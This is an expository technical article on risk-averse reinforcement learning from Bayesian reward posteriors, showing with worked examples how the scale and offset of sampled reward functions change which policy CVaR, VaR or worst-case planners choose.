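# Risk-averse policies from Bayesian reward posteriors and their dependence on the scale and offset of sampled rewards

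## What does it mean to plan cautiously over many possible reward functions?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, which are set by a reward function. For many real tasks, nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers have agents infer one from people's demonstrations of a task or their choices between pairs of behaviours. This evidence usually fits many reward functions about equally well. An agent can pick one and plan as if it were correct, or it can keep them all, weight each by its probability, and look for behaviour that would turn out tolerably even if one of the less favourable candidates were true. The second approach is cautious, or risk-averse, and most of its tools come from finance.

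### Decision processes and returns

The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward that arrives t steps after the first multiplied by γ^t.

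Suppose a delivery robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns 10 for reaching a customer's door, where the episode ends. The paved path takes four steps, so the path policy has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Cutting across the lawn takes two steps, so the lawn policy has a return of 0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c, where c is the penalty for driving onto the grass on the first step. The lawn policy is better if c = 1, when it returns 8, but worse if c = 2, when it returns 7.

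*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), which introduced a cautious planner named BROIL, writes a policy's return as a sum over state-action pairs. Each pair contributes its reward times the average discounted number of visits the policy makes to it. These visit counts depend only on the policy and the environment, so the return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and averaging two reward functions gives the average of their returns.

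### From human behaviour to a list of rewards

Now suppose nobody has told the robot the value of c. It has watched a person deliver parcels, but only on streets without lawns. It has good evidence that doors are worth reaching but almost none about grass, and more footage of the same streets would not add any.

Besides leaving gaps in coverage, an expert's behavior can fit more than one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which an expert keeps heading for one state, which then leads at random back to itself or to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the expert's behavior. They therefore infer a probability distribution over reward functions. They start from a prior, which represents beliefs held before seeing the expert act, and assume that the expert takes action a in state s with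 probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the best return available after taking a in s, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the expert's choices follow the reward. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the evidence into the posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing the data.

Preferences need a different formula for the evidence. A common model says that if two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) earn total discounted rewards G₁ and G₂, the person picks the first with probability

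exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Posteriors over reward functions rarely have a simple formula, so in practice they are represented by a list of samples. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler starts from an arbitrary reward function and proposes a small random change. If the change makes the reward function more probable under the posterior, the sampler accepts it. Otherwise, the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward function's posterior probability divided by the old one's. Because only this ratio matters, the sampler can run without computing the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. After many steps, the reward functions along the chain are approximate draws from the posterior. The researcher keeps N of these sampled rewards and gives each a weight of 1/N. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation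 Learning* that such a list can also come from preferences over demonstrations, as in Bayesian REX, or from a designer's rough reward function, as in inverse reward design.

Say the robot has ten sampled rewards that differ only in how they penalize grass, with penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7. The lawn policy then has ten equally likely returns: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5 and 2. The path policy returns 7.29 under all ten rewards.

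### Why the average leaves no room for caution

The risk-neutral policy is the one with the highest average return over the sampled rewards. Here that is the lawn, at 7.5 against 7.29.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to average the penalties first. The average penalty in the list is 1.5, and a robot that believed c = 1.5 would compute 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 for the lawn. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this always works. Because the return is linear in the reward, the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. A policy's regret under a sampled reward is the best return achievable under that reward minus the return the policy gets. The best achievable return does not depend on which policy the robot picks, so the policy with the best average return also has the smallest average regret.

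A risk-neutral planner could therefore replace the posterior with its mean. Ten samples that all had c = 1.5 would lead to the same decision as the spread-out list above. If the agent can't ask questions or learn more while acting, uncertainty about the reward changes its behaviour only if the objective gives bad samples more weight than good ones.

### Worst case, value at risk and conditional value at risk

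The crudest such objective is the worst case. The planner scores each policy by its lowest return over the sampled rewards, then picks the policy with the highest score. The lawn scores 2 and the path scores 7.29, so the robot stays on the path. Much of the earlier work on safe learning from demonstrations plans this way, but Brown and colleagues object that it makes agents too cautious. Their example is a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava. Each policy's score also depends on a single sample, however improbable, and drawing more samples can lower the score but never raise it.

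Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) soften this by using a chosen share of the samples, called the tail mass. With a tail mass of 20%, VaR is the largest number that the return reaches or exceeds with probability at least 80%. Eight of the lawn's ten returns are 7 or more, so its VaR is 7. CVaR is the average return over the worst 20% of samples, here (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5.

| Policy | Average | Worst case | VaR, tail mass 20% | CVaR, tail mass 20% |
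|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 7.5 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Path | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

Notation and sign conventions vary between papers. Brown and colleagues, and later Javed and colleagues, label both measures with a confidence level α, usually between 0.9 and 1. The tail mass is 1 − α, so their α = 0.95 means a tail mass of 5%, and the table above uses α = 0.8 in their notation. Finance papers also tend to measure losses, so they minimize CVaR, while a planner working with returns maximizes it. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* uses losses, and lists "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" among CVaR's other names.

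VaR is a poor guide to caution because it ignores how bad the worst returns are. If the lawn's worst return were −1000 instead of 2, its VaR at 20% would still be 7, but its CVaR would fall to −497.5. VaR is also hard to optimize. Brown and colleagues cite a proof that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. CVaR is easier to optimize, and for small decision processes they find the policy with the best CVaR using a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimization.

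One detail matters for lists of samples. The textbook definition of CVaR, for continuous distributions, averages all outcomes at or below the VaR. Applied to the lawn it would average 2, 5 and 7 and give 4.67, which is wrong, because three samples make up 30% of the probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat distributions built from finite samples. Both BROIL papers use a formula that holds for any distribution. For a tail mass δ and a return X that varies over the samples,

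CVaR = the maximum over σ of [ σ − (1/δ) × average of max(0, σ − X) ].

At σ = 7, the returns 5 and 2 fall short by 2 and 5, so the average shortfall over ten samples is 0.7 and the formula gives 7 − 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, as before. No other σ gives a higher value. If the tail mass is 25%, the tail holds two and a half samples, so the formula counts the third-worst return at half weight and gives a CVaR of 4.2. The abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this by saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability. At a tail mass of 5%, ten samples are too few to distinguish the tail from the worst case, because the tail is half of one sample and VaR, CVaR and the worst case are all 2.

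### Being wrong about the reward and being unlucky

Each return in the robot's list is already an average over randomness in the environment. Suppose that one time in ten the wheels stick in the grass and the parcel never arrives. The expected reward for arrival on the lawn route drops from 9 to 8.1, so all ten returns fall by 0.9 and the differences between them do not change.

A high CVaR over sampled rewards protects against a mistake about what people want, but not against a run of bad luck. A robot that maximized it could still strand one parcel in ten. Researchers call uncertainty about the reward epistemic and chance in the environment aleatoric. Most earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning, as Javed and colleagues note, takes the reward function as known and guards against chance. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a similar list of returns, but only under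 reward uncertainty is each return computed with a different reward function, whose scale and offset may differ from the others.

### Equivalent rewards

Two reward functions are equivalent in a given environment if they rank all policies identically. The simplest way to get an equivalent reward function is to multiply every reward by the same positive factor, the scale. Another is to change the rewards so that every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the offset.

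Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also proves that, apart from shaping and positive linear transformations, any change to the reward can make the agent choose badly unless one assumes more about the environment.

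The robot example shows why shaping is harmless. If Φ is 3 at the depot, 5 on the lawn and 0 everywhere else, including the door, the first step onto the lawn earns −c + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 − c. The second earns 10 − 5 = 5, which discounting turns into 4.5. The total is 6 − c, down from 9 − c without shaping. The path loses 3 on leaving the depot and nothing afterwards, so its return drops from 7.29 to 4.29. Both policies lose 3 because the potential of each later state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general result that shaping lowers the return of every policy by the average potential of the starting states, which makes it an offset on returns.

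In a process that never ends, adding a constant to the reward at each time step amounts to the same thing, but the robot's episodes end at different times. A per-step offset of −1 lowers the lawn policy's return by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the path policy's by about 3.44. The path policy was ahead with c = 2, but this offset puts the lawn policy ahead.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complete the account. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of positive scaling, shaping and what they call S′-redistribution turns one into the other. S′-redistribution shifts reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same, so it does not affect any policy's return. For a planner, all of this comes down to two numbers. If R and R′ are equivalent,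 there are a positive a and some b such that, for every policy,

return under R′ = a × return under R + b.

### What demonstrations and preferences leave open

Skalse and co-authors showed how much of a and b can be determined from unlimited data when people behave exactly as the model assumes. The table restates their results in terms of scale and offset.

| Data | Scale | Offset | Ranking of policies |
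|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal expert | open | open | open, apart from which policies are optimal |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert, β known | fixed | open | fixed |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories, β known | fixed | open | fixed |
| Noisy choices between fragments of any length, β known | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories | open | open | fixed |

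Under the assumed model, noisy choices reveal more about rewards than perfect ones because the error rate depends on how much the two trajectories differ in reward. A person who picks the better trajectory 60% of the time reveals a difference of about 0.4/β, and one who picks it 99% of the time reveals a difference of about 4.6/β. The choices of a person who never errs show only which trajectory is better, not by how much.

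Those same figures show that the "fixed" entries for scale are fragile. The parameter β appears only multiplied by the reward, so halving β and doubling every reward gives exactly the same predictions, and the choice of β therefore sets the scale. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as just a parameter of their model. If real people err in some other pattern, the inferred scale reflects the mismatch, so someone careless looks like someone with little at stake. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for preferences depend very heavily on the precise form of the noise.

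A similar caution applies to the fixed offset in the fourth row, which relies on comparing fragments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty fragment. If both fragments always have the same length, a per-step offset adds the same amount to each and cancels. With finite data, even more about the reward function remains undetermined.

Little of this matters for an agent that plans with a single reward function. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity left by noisy demonstrations "unproblematic", because every remaining candidate ranks policies the same way. They say this holds only if the expert really behaves as modelled, which they consider unrealistic, and the agent acts in the environment where it learned.

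Their reassurance does not cover cautious planning, which compares returns across different sampled rewards. To find the worst fifth of the lawn's returns, the robot ranked a 2 from one sampled reward against a 5 from another and a 7 from a third, as if all of them had the same units and the same zero. In the lawn example they did, because the ten rewards agreed on the value of reaching the door. A real posterior doesn't guarantee this, so the cautious policy might change if each sampled reward were replaced by an equivalent one with its own scale and offset.

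## Why does changing the scale or zero point of each sampled reward change the cautious policy?

The delivery robot's ten sampled rewards penalize driving on the lawn. A penalty of 7 for taking the lawn is equivalent to no penalty for the lawn and a reward of 7 for every other way out of the depot, because switching from the first to the second adds 7 to every policy's return. Shaping with a potential of −7 at the depot makes this change.

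Suppose the ten samples represent the same candidates for what people want, but use bonuses for staying off the grass instead of fines for driving on it. The lawn policy now returns 9 under every sample. The path policy returns 7.29 plus the bonus, which comes to 7.29 under five samples and 14.29 under the one with the largest bonus. The lawn policy still leads by 0.21 on average. At a tail mass of 20%, however, its CVaR rises from 3.5 to 9 while the path policy's stays at 7.29, so the cautious robot now drives across the grass instead of keeping to the path. Using VaR leads to the same switch, because the lawn policy's VaR rises from 7 to 9 while the path policy's stays at 7.29.

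If V_i is a policy's return under sampled reward i, replacing that reward with an equivalent one changes the return to a_i V_i + B_i, where a_i is positive and neither a_i nor B_i depends on the policy. For a cautious planner, it matters whether a_i and B_i vary between samples.

This example has two equally likely rewards and three fixed policies. Policy A returns 2 under the first reward and 10 under the second, B returns 6 and 3, and C returns 4 and 7. With a tail mass of one half, CVaR is the lower of a policy's two returns. The table shows the effect of changing only the second reward.

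| Change to the second reward | A | B | C | Highest mean | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 10 | 6, 3 | 4, 7 | A | C |
| Subtract 6 | 2, 4 | 6, −3 | 4, 1 | A | A |
| Add 6 | 2, 16 | 6, 9 | 4, 13 | A | B |
| Multiply by 1/4 | 2, 2.5 | 6, 0.75 | 4, 1.75 | B | A |

### One scale and one offset for all samples

If every sample has the same a and the same B, nothing happens to the choice. To see this for CVaR, take the formula that maximizes over σ, apply it to aX + B, and substitute σ = aσ′ + B. The shortfall max(0, σ − aX − B) becomes a × max(0, σ′ − X), so the expression in brackets is a times the old one, plus B. Hence

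CVaR(aX + B) = a × CVaR(X) + B.

VaR follows the same rule, because a return of at least x before the change becomes a return of at least ax + B after it. Tripling all six returns in the example and then subtracting 5 changes the CVaRs of A, B and C from 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 4 and 7, so C still has the highest.

These rules come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sound measure of risk should have, including respect for shifts and positive scaling. A bank should not rank its portfolios differently after converting its accounts from dollars to yen or setting aside a fixed sum in cash. Rockafellar and Uryasev credit Georg Pflug with proving that CVaR is coherent, meaning that it has all four properties. VaR fails a different requirement, the one about combining portfolios.

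A bank's scenarios are all in one currency, but each sampled reward has its own units, and the data may not determine how to convert between them. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that worst-case planning over a set of reward functions gives the same policy when the whole set is rescaled by one factor and shifted by one constant. It also warns that this is different from being robust to all rescaled and shifted versions at once. If the shifts were unlimited, no policy could be robust in that sense, because every policy's worst case would be minus infinity.

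### A different offset for each sample

If the B_i vary while every a_i stays at 1, a policy's average return is the average of its V_i plus the average of the B_i. That second average is the same for all policies, so the risk-neutral choice cannot change. In the table, it is A for every offset.

A small offset can change the cautious choice. If we add an offset b to the second reward, the CVaRs of A, B and C become min(2, 10 + b), min(6, 3 + b) and min(4, 7 + b). A has the highest CVaR when b is below −5, C when b is between −5 and 1, and B when b is above 1. So the planner picks the compromise policy C only when the two zero points are fairly close together. Outside that range it still maximizes CVaR, but it picks the best policy for one reward (A for the second, B for the first) instead of hedging between them.

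CVaR can also be written as the lowest weighted average return that an opponent can force on a policy by choosing weights for the sampled rewards. The weights must average 1, and none can exceed 1/δ, where δ is the tail mass. For any fixed weights, the offsets add the same amount to every policy's weighted average, but they affect which weights make that average lowest. A low offset on one reward lowers every policy's return under it, so the opponent tends to give that reward more weight whatever the policy. With b = −6, the opponent uses the second reward against both B and C, even though C does quite well under it.

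Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply this form of CVaR to the trajectories that one policy might produce under a single reward function, not to a set of sampled rewards. They subtract the reward of a fixed reference trajectory from every trajectory's reward. Under a single reward function, this amount is constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Across sampled rewards, the amount differs from sample to sample because the reference trajectory's reward does. Code that correctly uses this subtraction with a single reward function can therefore change the result when CVaR is taken over sampled rewards.

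Adding the same constant vector to every option's features can also give each sampled reward its own offset. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer what a designer meant from a rough reward function. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, so each sampled set of weights converts the added vector into a different offset. In their two-action example, they shift the features so that the second action's are all zero. A worst-case planner then takes the second action unless every sampled reward prefers the first. They call this clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary.

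The same method works for more than two policies. Subtracting a policy P's return from every policy's return under each sampled reward gives P a score of zero under all samples. Any other policy that does worse than P under at least one sample then has a worst case below zero. Suitable offsets can therefore give any policy the best worst case, provided no other policy does at least as well under every sampled reward. The method is weaker with a larger tail mass, because another policy's small loss under one sample can be outweighed by its gains elsewhere in the tail. Rules that fix each sample's zero before the comparison would remove the dependence on b, but the choice of zero affects which policy is selected.

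Changing the scales and offsets of the sampled rewards can change which policy has the higher CVaR only if the samples disagree about how to rank policies. If one policy beats another under every sampled reward, it still does after each reward is given its own positive scale and offset, so it still has the higher CVaR. Enough data from a noisy expert who behaves as modelled would narrow the posterior to rewards that all rank policies the same way. The scales and offsets would then no longer affect the choice of policy, but there would also be no disagreement left to be cautious about.

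### Randomizing makes the shift gradual

The example so far compares three fixed policies, but Brown and colleagues let BROIL randomize, which can improve the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, gives an example with two actions and two possible rewards. The first action yields 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and the second action does the reverse. Choosing each action half the time gives the best worst case.

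If the policy can randomize, a coin toss between B and C returns 5 under both rewards, which beats C's worst case of 4. The best mixture still depends on the offset b added to the second reward. Subtracting 6 makes it 60% A and 40% C, with a return of 2.8 under both rewards, while adding 6 makes it pure B. As b rises from −8 to 3, the best mixture changes gradually from pure A, through pure C at −3, to pure B, whereas without randomization the policy switches suddenly.

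### A different scale for each sample

Changing the scale is worse than changing the zero point because it also affects the risk-neutral planner. The average of a_i V_i is a weighted average of the V_i, so for that planner, multiplying a reward by a_i is equivalent to multiplying its probability by a_i and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. In the last row of the table, multiplying the second reward by 1/4 gives the same decision as assigning probability 0.8 to the first reward and 0.2 to the second. The best policy on average becomes B, which is the best policy under the first reward.

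Caution does not correct this but pushes the choice the other way. In that row, the cautious planner chooses A under CVaR, the favourite under the second reward. Shrinking a reward whose returns are all positive moves them closer to zero, which here puts them below the returns under the first reward. The cautious planner therefore mostly follows the second reward, while the risk-neutral planner now mostly follows the first because its returns are larger.

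This depends on the returns being positive. Subtracting 12 from all six returns changes neither choice by itself. It gives A returns of −10 and −2, B −6 and −9, and C −8 and −5. We can then multiply the second reward by 1/4 or by 4.

| Scale of the second reward | Highest CVaR, all returns positive | Highest CVaR, all returns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | A | B |
| 1 | C | C |
| 4 | B | A |

The two columns show opposite trends. When all returns are positive, the worst samples tend to be those with a small scale, and when all are negative, those with a large scale. Scaling V_i + c by a_i gives a_i V_i + a_i c, so a harmless constant c shared by all samples becomes an offset a_i c that differs between them. The risk-neutral choices do not depend on c. In both columns, they are B at a scale of 1/4 and A at the other two scales.

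The zero point of a task's reward is often an arbitrary choice. A navigation task has negative returns if it penalises each step, and positive returns if it rewards arrival. If the sampled rewards differ mostly in scale, a cautious planner in the first case guards against the samples with the largest scale, where the most is at stake. In the second case it guards against the samples with the smallest scale, where the least is at stake, which is not what people mean by caution. Caution makes more sense when returns fall on both sides of zero, as they do if zero represents an acceptable default. A large scale then makes good policies look better and bad ones worse, and a sample falls in the lower tail for a policy when it gives that policy a strongly negative return.

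### What a wide spread of offsets does

A real posterior has many samples, each with its own offset. In the Gaussian case, the combined effect of these offsets has a simple form if they are independent of the other differences between the samples.

Rockafellar and Uryasev show that for a normally distributed loss, CVaR is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. For returns the sign flips:

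CVaR = mean − k × standard deviation.

The constant k is the height of the standard normal curve at the tail's cut-off divided by the tail mass. At a tail mass of 5% that is 0.103/0.05, or about 2.06. Now let each sampled reward have its own offset, normal with mean zero and standard deviation t, and independent of the returns. Variances of independent quantities add, so a policy with standard deviation s across the samples has

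CVaR = mean − k√(s² + t²).

Take one policy whose return averages 5 across the samples, with a standard deviation of 3, and another that returns 3 under every sample.

| Standard deviation of the offset (t) | CVaR of the gamble | CVaR of the sure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.19 | 3.00 |
| 2 | −2.44 | −1.13 |
| 5 | −7.03 | −7.31 |
| 10 | −16.54 | −17.63 |

Without offsets, the cautious planner prefers the sure 3 by a wide margin. The two policies tie when √(9 + t²) − t = 2/k, which happens at t ≈ 4.2, and above that the planner takes the gamble. The offset makes the "sure" policy's return uncertain too, and because standard deviations don't add, the gamble's own uncertainty increases the penalty only slightly. The increase is k(√(s² + t²) − t), which is close to ks²/(2t) for large t and shrinks towards zero as t grows, leaving only the difference in means to separate the policies. With a smaller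 tail mass, the switch still happens, but at a larger t. At 1%, k is about 2.67 and the tie is at t ≈ 5.6.

A wide prior over zero points can therefore make a planner that looks at the worst 5% of samples choose as if it were risk-neutral. With 1,000 samples, the tail holds 50. If the offsets vary widely enough, the 50 samples with the lowest offsets form the tail for every policy, so the planner maximizes average return over 50 samples selected by chance. For the gamble, this average has a standard error of about 0.42, so the option whose mean is higher by 2 nearly always has the higher tail average too. If the tail holds only one or two samples, the result is closer to the A, B and C example, where the reward with the lowest zero determines the policy.

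The pull towards the mean does not depend on normal distributions. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that for any finite list of gambles with different means and finite moments, there is an independent background risk that, when added to all of them, makes each gamble stochastically dominate every gamble with a lower mean. This means it is at least as likely to reach every threshold, and more likely to reach some. VaR and CVaR then rank the gambles in the same order as their means at every tail mass. Normal noise is not enough, because k grows without limit as the tail mass shrinks. The background risk in the proof is almost normal, with a small heavier-tailed component.

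It may also need to be large. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, their construction has a standard deviation of $3,525. By the formula above, a planner with its tail mass fixed at 5% would accept the same bet if a normal offset had a standard deviation of only about $125. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophical argument for judging options by stochastic dominance, gives an example that needs less spread. An option that saves two lives or loses one, with equal chances, dominates doing nothing if the background density never falls by more than half over any interval of length 3. A two-sided exponential distribution meets that condition if its standard deviation is at least about 6.1.

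In both of those works, the background risk is a real one, from unemployment, house prices or everything else of value in the world, and someone who already bears it may have good reason to mind a small extra gamble less. The offset of a sampled reward is an arbitrary part of how the sample represents a ranking of policies, not a risk that anyone bears, so it gives the robot no reason to be less cautious about the grass.

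### When the offset is not independent

Independence is a strong assumption. With shifted features, for instance, the same weights determine both a sample's offset and its returns, so the two will usually be correlated. A correlation of ρ adds 2ρst to the variance, and for large t the extra penalty on an uncertain policy then tends to kρs instead of zero. The gamble has s = 3, so ρ = 0.5 lowers its score by about 3.1 and the sure policy wins again, however widely the offsets vary. With ρ = −0.5, the gamble's score *rises* by 3.1, because its returns tend to be high where the offset is low and so partly cancel the variation in a meaningless offset. The planner would then accept the gamble even at a mean somewhat below 3, which makes a cautious objective risk-seeking about what people want.

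### A measure that ignores independent offsets

Independent offsets can change which policy is chosen under CVaR because, at least in the Gaussian case, CVaR subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Brown and colleagues note that BROIL could instead use entropic risk, which weights bad outcomes exponentially. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive entropic risk as a way to score a language model's responses under an uncertain reward. For Gaussian rewards, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, where c is a positive constant and smaller values mean more caution. An independent offset adds t² to every policy's variance, so it lowers every policy's score by the same t²/(2c) and does not change which policy is chosen.

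Pomatto and colleagues proved that a ranking of gambles must be risk-neutral if it never places a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it and stays the same whatever independent background risk is added to both. For any two gambles with different means, some background risk makes the one with the higher mean dominant, so the ranking must place that one higher even without the background risk. Entropic risk is an exception only because it assigns minus infinity to every option when the background risk has a heavy enough lower tail, and then it cannot rank them.

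Its choice can also change when every sampled reward is multiplied by the same number. With c = 3, the gamble scores 5 − 9/6 = 3.5 and beats the sure policy's 3. If every sampled reward is doubled, the gamble scores 10 − 36/6 = 4 and loses to the sure policy's 6. CVaR would make the same choice both times. This matters for learned rewards because the assumed β sets their scale, so a researcher's guess about how carefully people choose would affect how cautious the robot is.

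## How does the prior set the spread in scale and offset?

Data affect a posterior only through the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the assumed model of human behaviour. If two reward functions give the same likelihood, their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. In the usual models, adding an offset to the reward function leaves the likelihood the same, and increasing the scale leaves it nearly the same when people's choices never conflict.

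### The two likelihoods

For demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir multiply together one term for each observed choice of an action a in a state x:

exp(βQ*(x, a)) / (sum over all actions b of exp(βQ*(x, b))).

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) models preferences between two trajectories with the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier, using undiscounted rewards. Its method, Bayesian REX, needs far less computation than methods that use Q*, because finding Q* requires solving the whole decision process again for every reward function the sampler proposes, while a trajectory's total reward is a sum over recorded states.

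Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a process that never ends raises every Q* by c/(1 − γ). This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change. In the Bradley-Terry model, the constant also cancels if both trajectories have the same length. If the preferred one is d steps longer, the odds in its favour are multiplied by exp(βcd), so the comparison gives evidence about c.

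Scale works differently, because multiplying the reward is equivalent to multiplying β. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation s, halving β and doubling s gives the old posterior with every sampled reward doubled. Multiplying all the sampled rewards by a common positive factor does not change which policy CVaR chooses, but changing only β or only s can.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of β alone. If the model expert almost never errs (high β), arbitrarily small differences in reward are enough to explain the demonstrations, but if it errs often (low β), explaining the same demonstrations requires large differences.

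### Consistent choices do not limit the scale

Let Δ be the preferred trajectory's total reward minus the other's. The Bradley-Terry term is then 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). If a reward function agrees with every choice in the data, no Δ is negative, and multiplying the reward by a number above 1 brings each term closer to 1 or leaves it at one half. Larger scales therefore fit at least as well, and only the prior keeps the scale finite. The same holds for demonstrations in which every action is the best available under the candidate reward.

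Suppose a person compares the same two deliveries ten times, with β = 1 and a Gaussian prior on the difference in reward between them. The table gives the posterior mean of that difference.

| Choices for the first delivery | Prior sd 1 | Prior sd 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

When one choice dissents, the likelihood peaks at a difference of ln 9, about 2.2, and falls beyond it, so making the prior ten times as wide only doubles the estimate. When no choice dissents, the same change raises the estimate almost sixfold.

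In explaining a prior that requires non-negative returns, Brown and colleagues describe the Bayesian REX likelihood as invariant to affine transformations of the reward, meaning changes of scale and offset. For a fixed β, adding a constant to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged when the compared trajectories have equal length, but rescaling the reward changes it.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying a flat prior over all real numbers if one is unwilling to set a maximum reward. In a process that never ends, this prior gives no posterior to sample from, whatever the data. Adding any constant c to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the total probability is infinite. A Markov chain would still produce numbers, but its average reward would drift without settling.

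### The average reward keeps its prior spread

With a proper prior, the spread of the offset can be worked out exactly. Take S states whose rewards are independent under the prior, each Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Split every reward function into its average over the states, m, and the deviations from that average, D. Under this prior m and D are independent. Adding a constant to all rewards changes m but not D, so the likelihood depends only on D, and

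p(m, D | data) ∝ p(m) × p(D) × p(data | D).

Demonstrations don't change the factor for m. However many the agent sees, the average reward keeps its prior standard deviation of s/√S and stays independent of D.

Every policy collects m at each step, which adds m/(1 − γ) to its return. Across the sampled rewards this is an offset with standard deviation

s / (√S × (1 − γ)).

For s = 1, S = 100 and γ = 0.95, the spread in offset is 1/(10 × 0.05) = 2. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases it to 10. This is well above the value of about 4.2 at which, by the Gaussian formula, a CVaR planner gives up a sure 3 for the riskier policy with a mean of 5. Describing the task with four times as many states, at the same discount factor, would halve the spread. Both changes affect the spread for reasons unrelated to how unsure the agent is about what people want.

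Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *KD-BIRL* that the posterior from their method of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning concentrates on the equivalence class of the true reward function, not on a single function. How the probability spreads within that class still depends on the prior, even with more data of the same kind.

The shared offset also matters for how software stores a posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) models the covariances between action values, partly because constant shifts in those values do not affect the likelihood. A method that stored only a separate standard deviation for each value would treat one shared unknown as many independent ones, and so would assign risk to differences between policies even when the data had determined those differences.

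### Harmless equivalence and real ignorance

The delivery robot has never seen anyone near a lawn, so its weight on grass also keeps its prior spread. Algebraically, this weight is like the average reward, because the likelihood doesn't change with either. On the streets where the robot gathered its data, they are also equally harmless. No available policy there touches grass, so changing the weight on grass gives an equivalent reward function.

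When a lawn appears, changing the weight on grass can reverse the ranking of the lawn and the path, but changing the average reward still leaves the ranking of all policies the same. A planner can therefore discard the spread in the average reward without loss, but it needs the spread in the weight on grass to have any reason for caution. Which directions of spread are harmless depends on the policies available where the agent will act, so they can't be identified from the posterior alone.

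Unobserved directions can outnumber observed ones. In its Atari experiments, Bayesian REX learns 64 weights from rankings of 12 demonstrations. The likelihood depends on the weights only through differences between the demonstrations' feature totals, and 12 totals have at most 11 independent differences. The rankings therefore leave at least 53 of the 64 directions to the prior, although the demonstrations also helped to train the features.

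### A shortcut across unknown ground

Suppose the reward for each step on pavement is known to be −1. Ignoring discounting, a long route with five paved steps has a return of −5. A shortcut takes two paved steps and crosses two cells of a terrain that is absent from the data. If w is the reward for each unknown cell, the shortcut has a return of −2 + 2w. Compared with the long route, it gains 3 from taking fewer paved steps and adds 2w from the unknown cells.

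Let the prior on w be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. On average the shortcut is better by 3 whatever s is, so the risk-neutral robot always takes it. The standard deviation of 2w is 2s, and at a tail mass of 5% the CVaR of a Gaussian lies about 2.06 standard deviations below its mean. The cautious robot takes the shortcut if

3 − 2.06 × 2s > 0,

that is, if s is below about 0.73. No observation of the person bears on this number. A designer who types 0.5 into the prior gets a robot that crosses, and one who types 1 gets a robot that goes around.

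The threshold also depends on whether the two cells have the same terrain. If they had different terrains with independent weights, a high weight on one could offset a low weight on the other, and the robot would cross for any s below about 1.03.

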